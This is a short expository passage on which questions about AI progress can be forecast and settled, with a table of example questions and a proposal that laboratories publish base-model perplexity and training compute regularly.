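A forecast needs a list of candidates, a date and an agreed way to settle the answer. Questions about new ideas often have none of these, although questions about released models usually have all three.

| Question | How people would settle it | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Which company will lead Arena next month? | A public ranking at a fixed time | Last month's winner is a good guess |
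| Which company will lead it in six months? | The same ranking | Last month's winner has been a poor guess |
| Will the best Chinese model be less than a year behind? | Epoch AI's index or a similar scale | Probably, if the usual gap continues |
| Will a new laboratory have a frontier model by 2030? | A ranking and a rule for what counts as frontier | Too early to say |
| Who will build AGI first? | No agreed test | Nothing to score yet |
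| Who will have the next new idea? | Historians, if the laboratory ever discloses it | Very little |

Nobody in 2016 could have run a prediction market on who would invent the Transformer, because writing the question would have required describing the Transformer in enough detail to invent it. Forecasters can ask about broader categories, such as whether the next large fall in training costs will come from a company or a university. But they can settle such a question only if the laboratory responsible discloses its method, which it might never do.

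More regular measurements could make some of these questions easier to answer. According to *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If several companies published these figures every month and included their internal models, outsiders could forecast the next value and notice a sudden improvement before any release. To tell whether the improvement came from a new idea or just from more chips, they would also need the training compute, which OpenAI stopped publishing with GPT-4.
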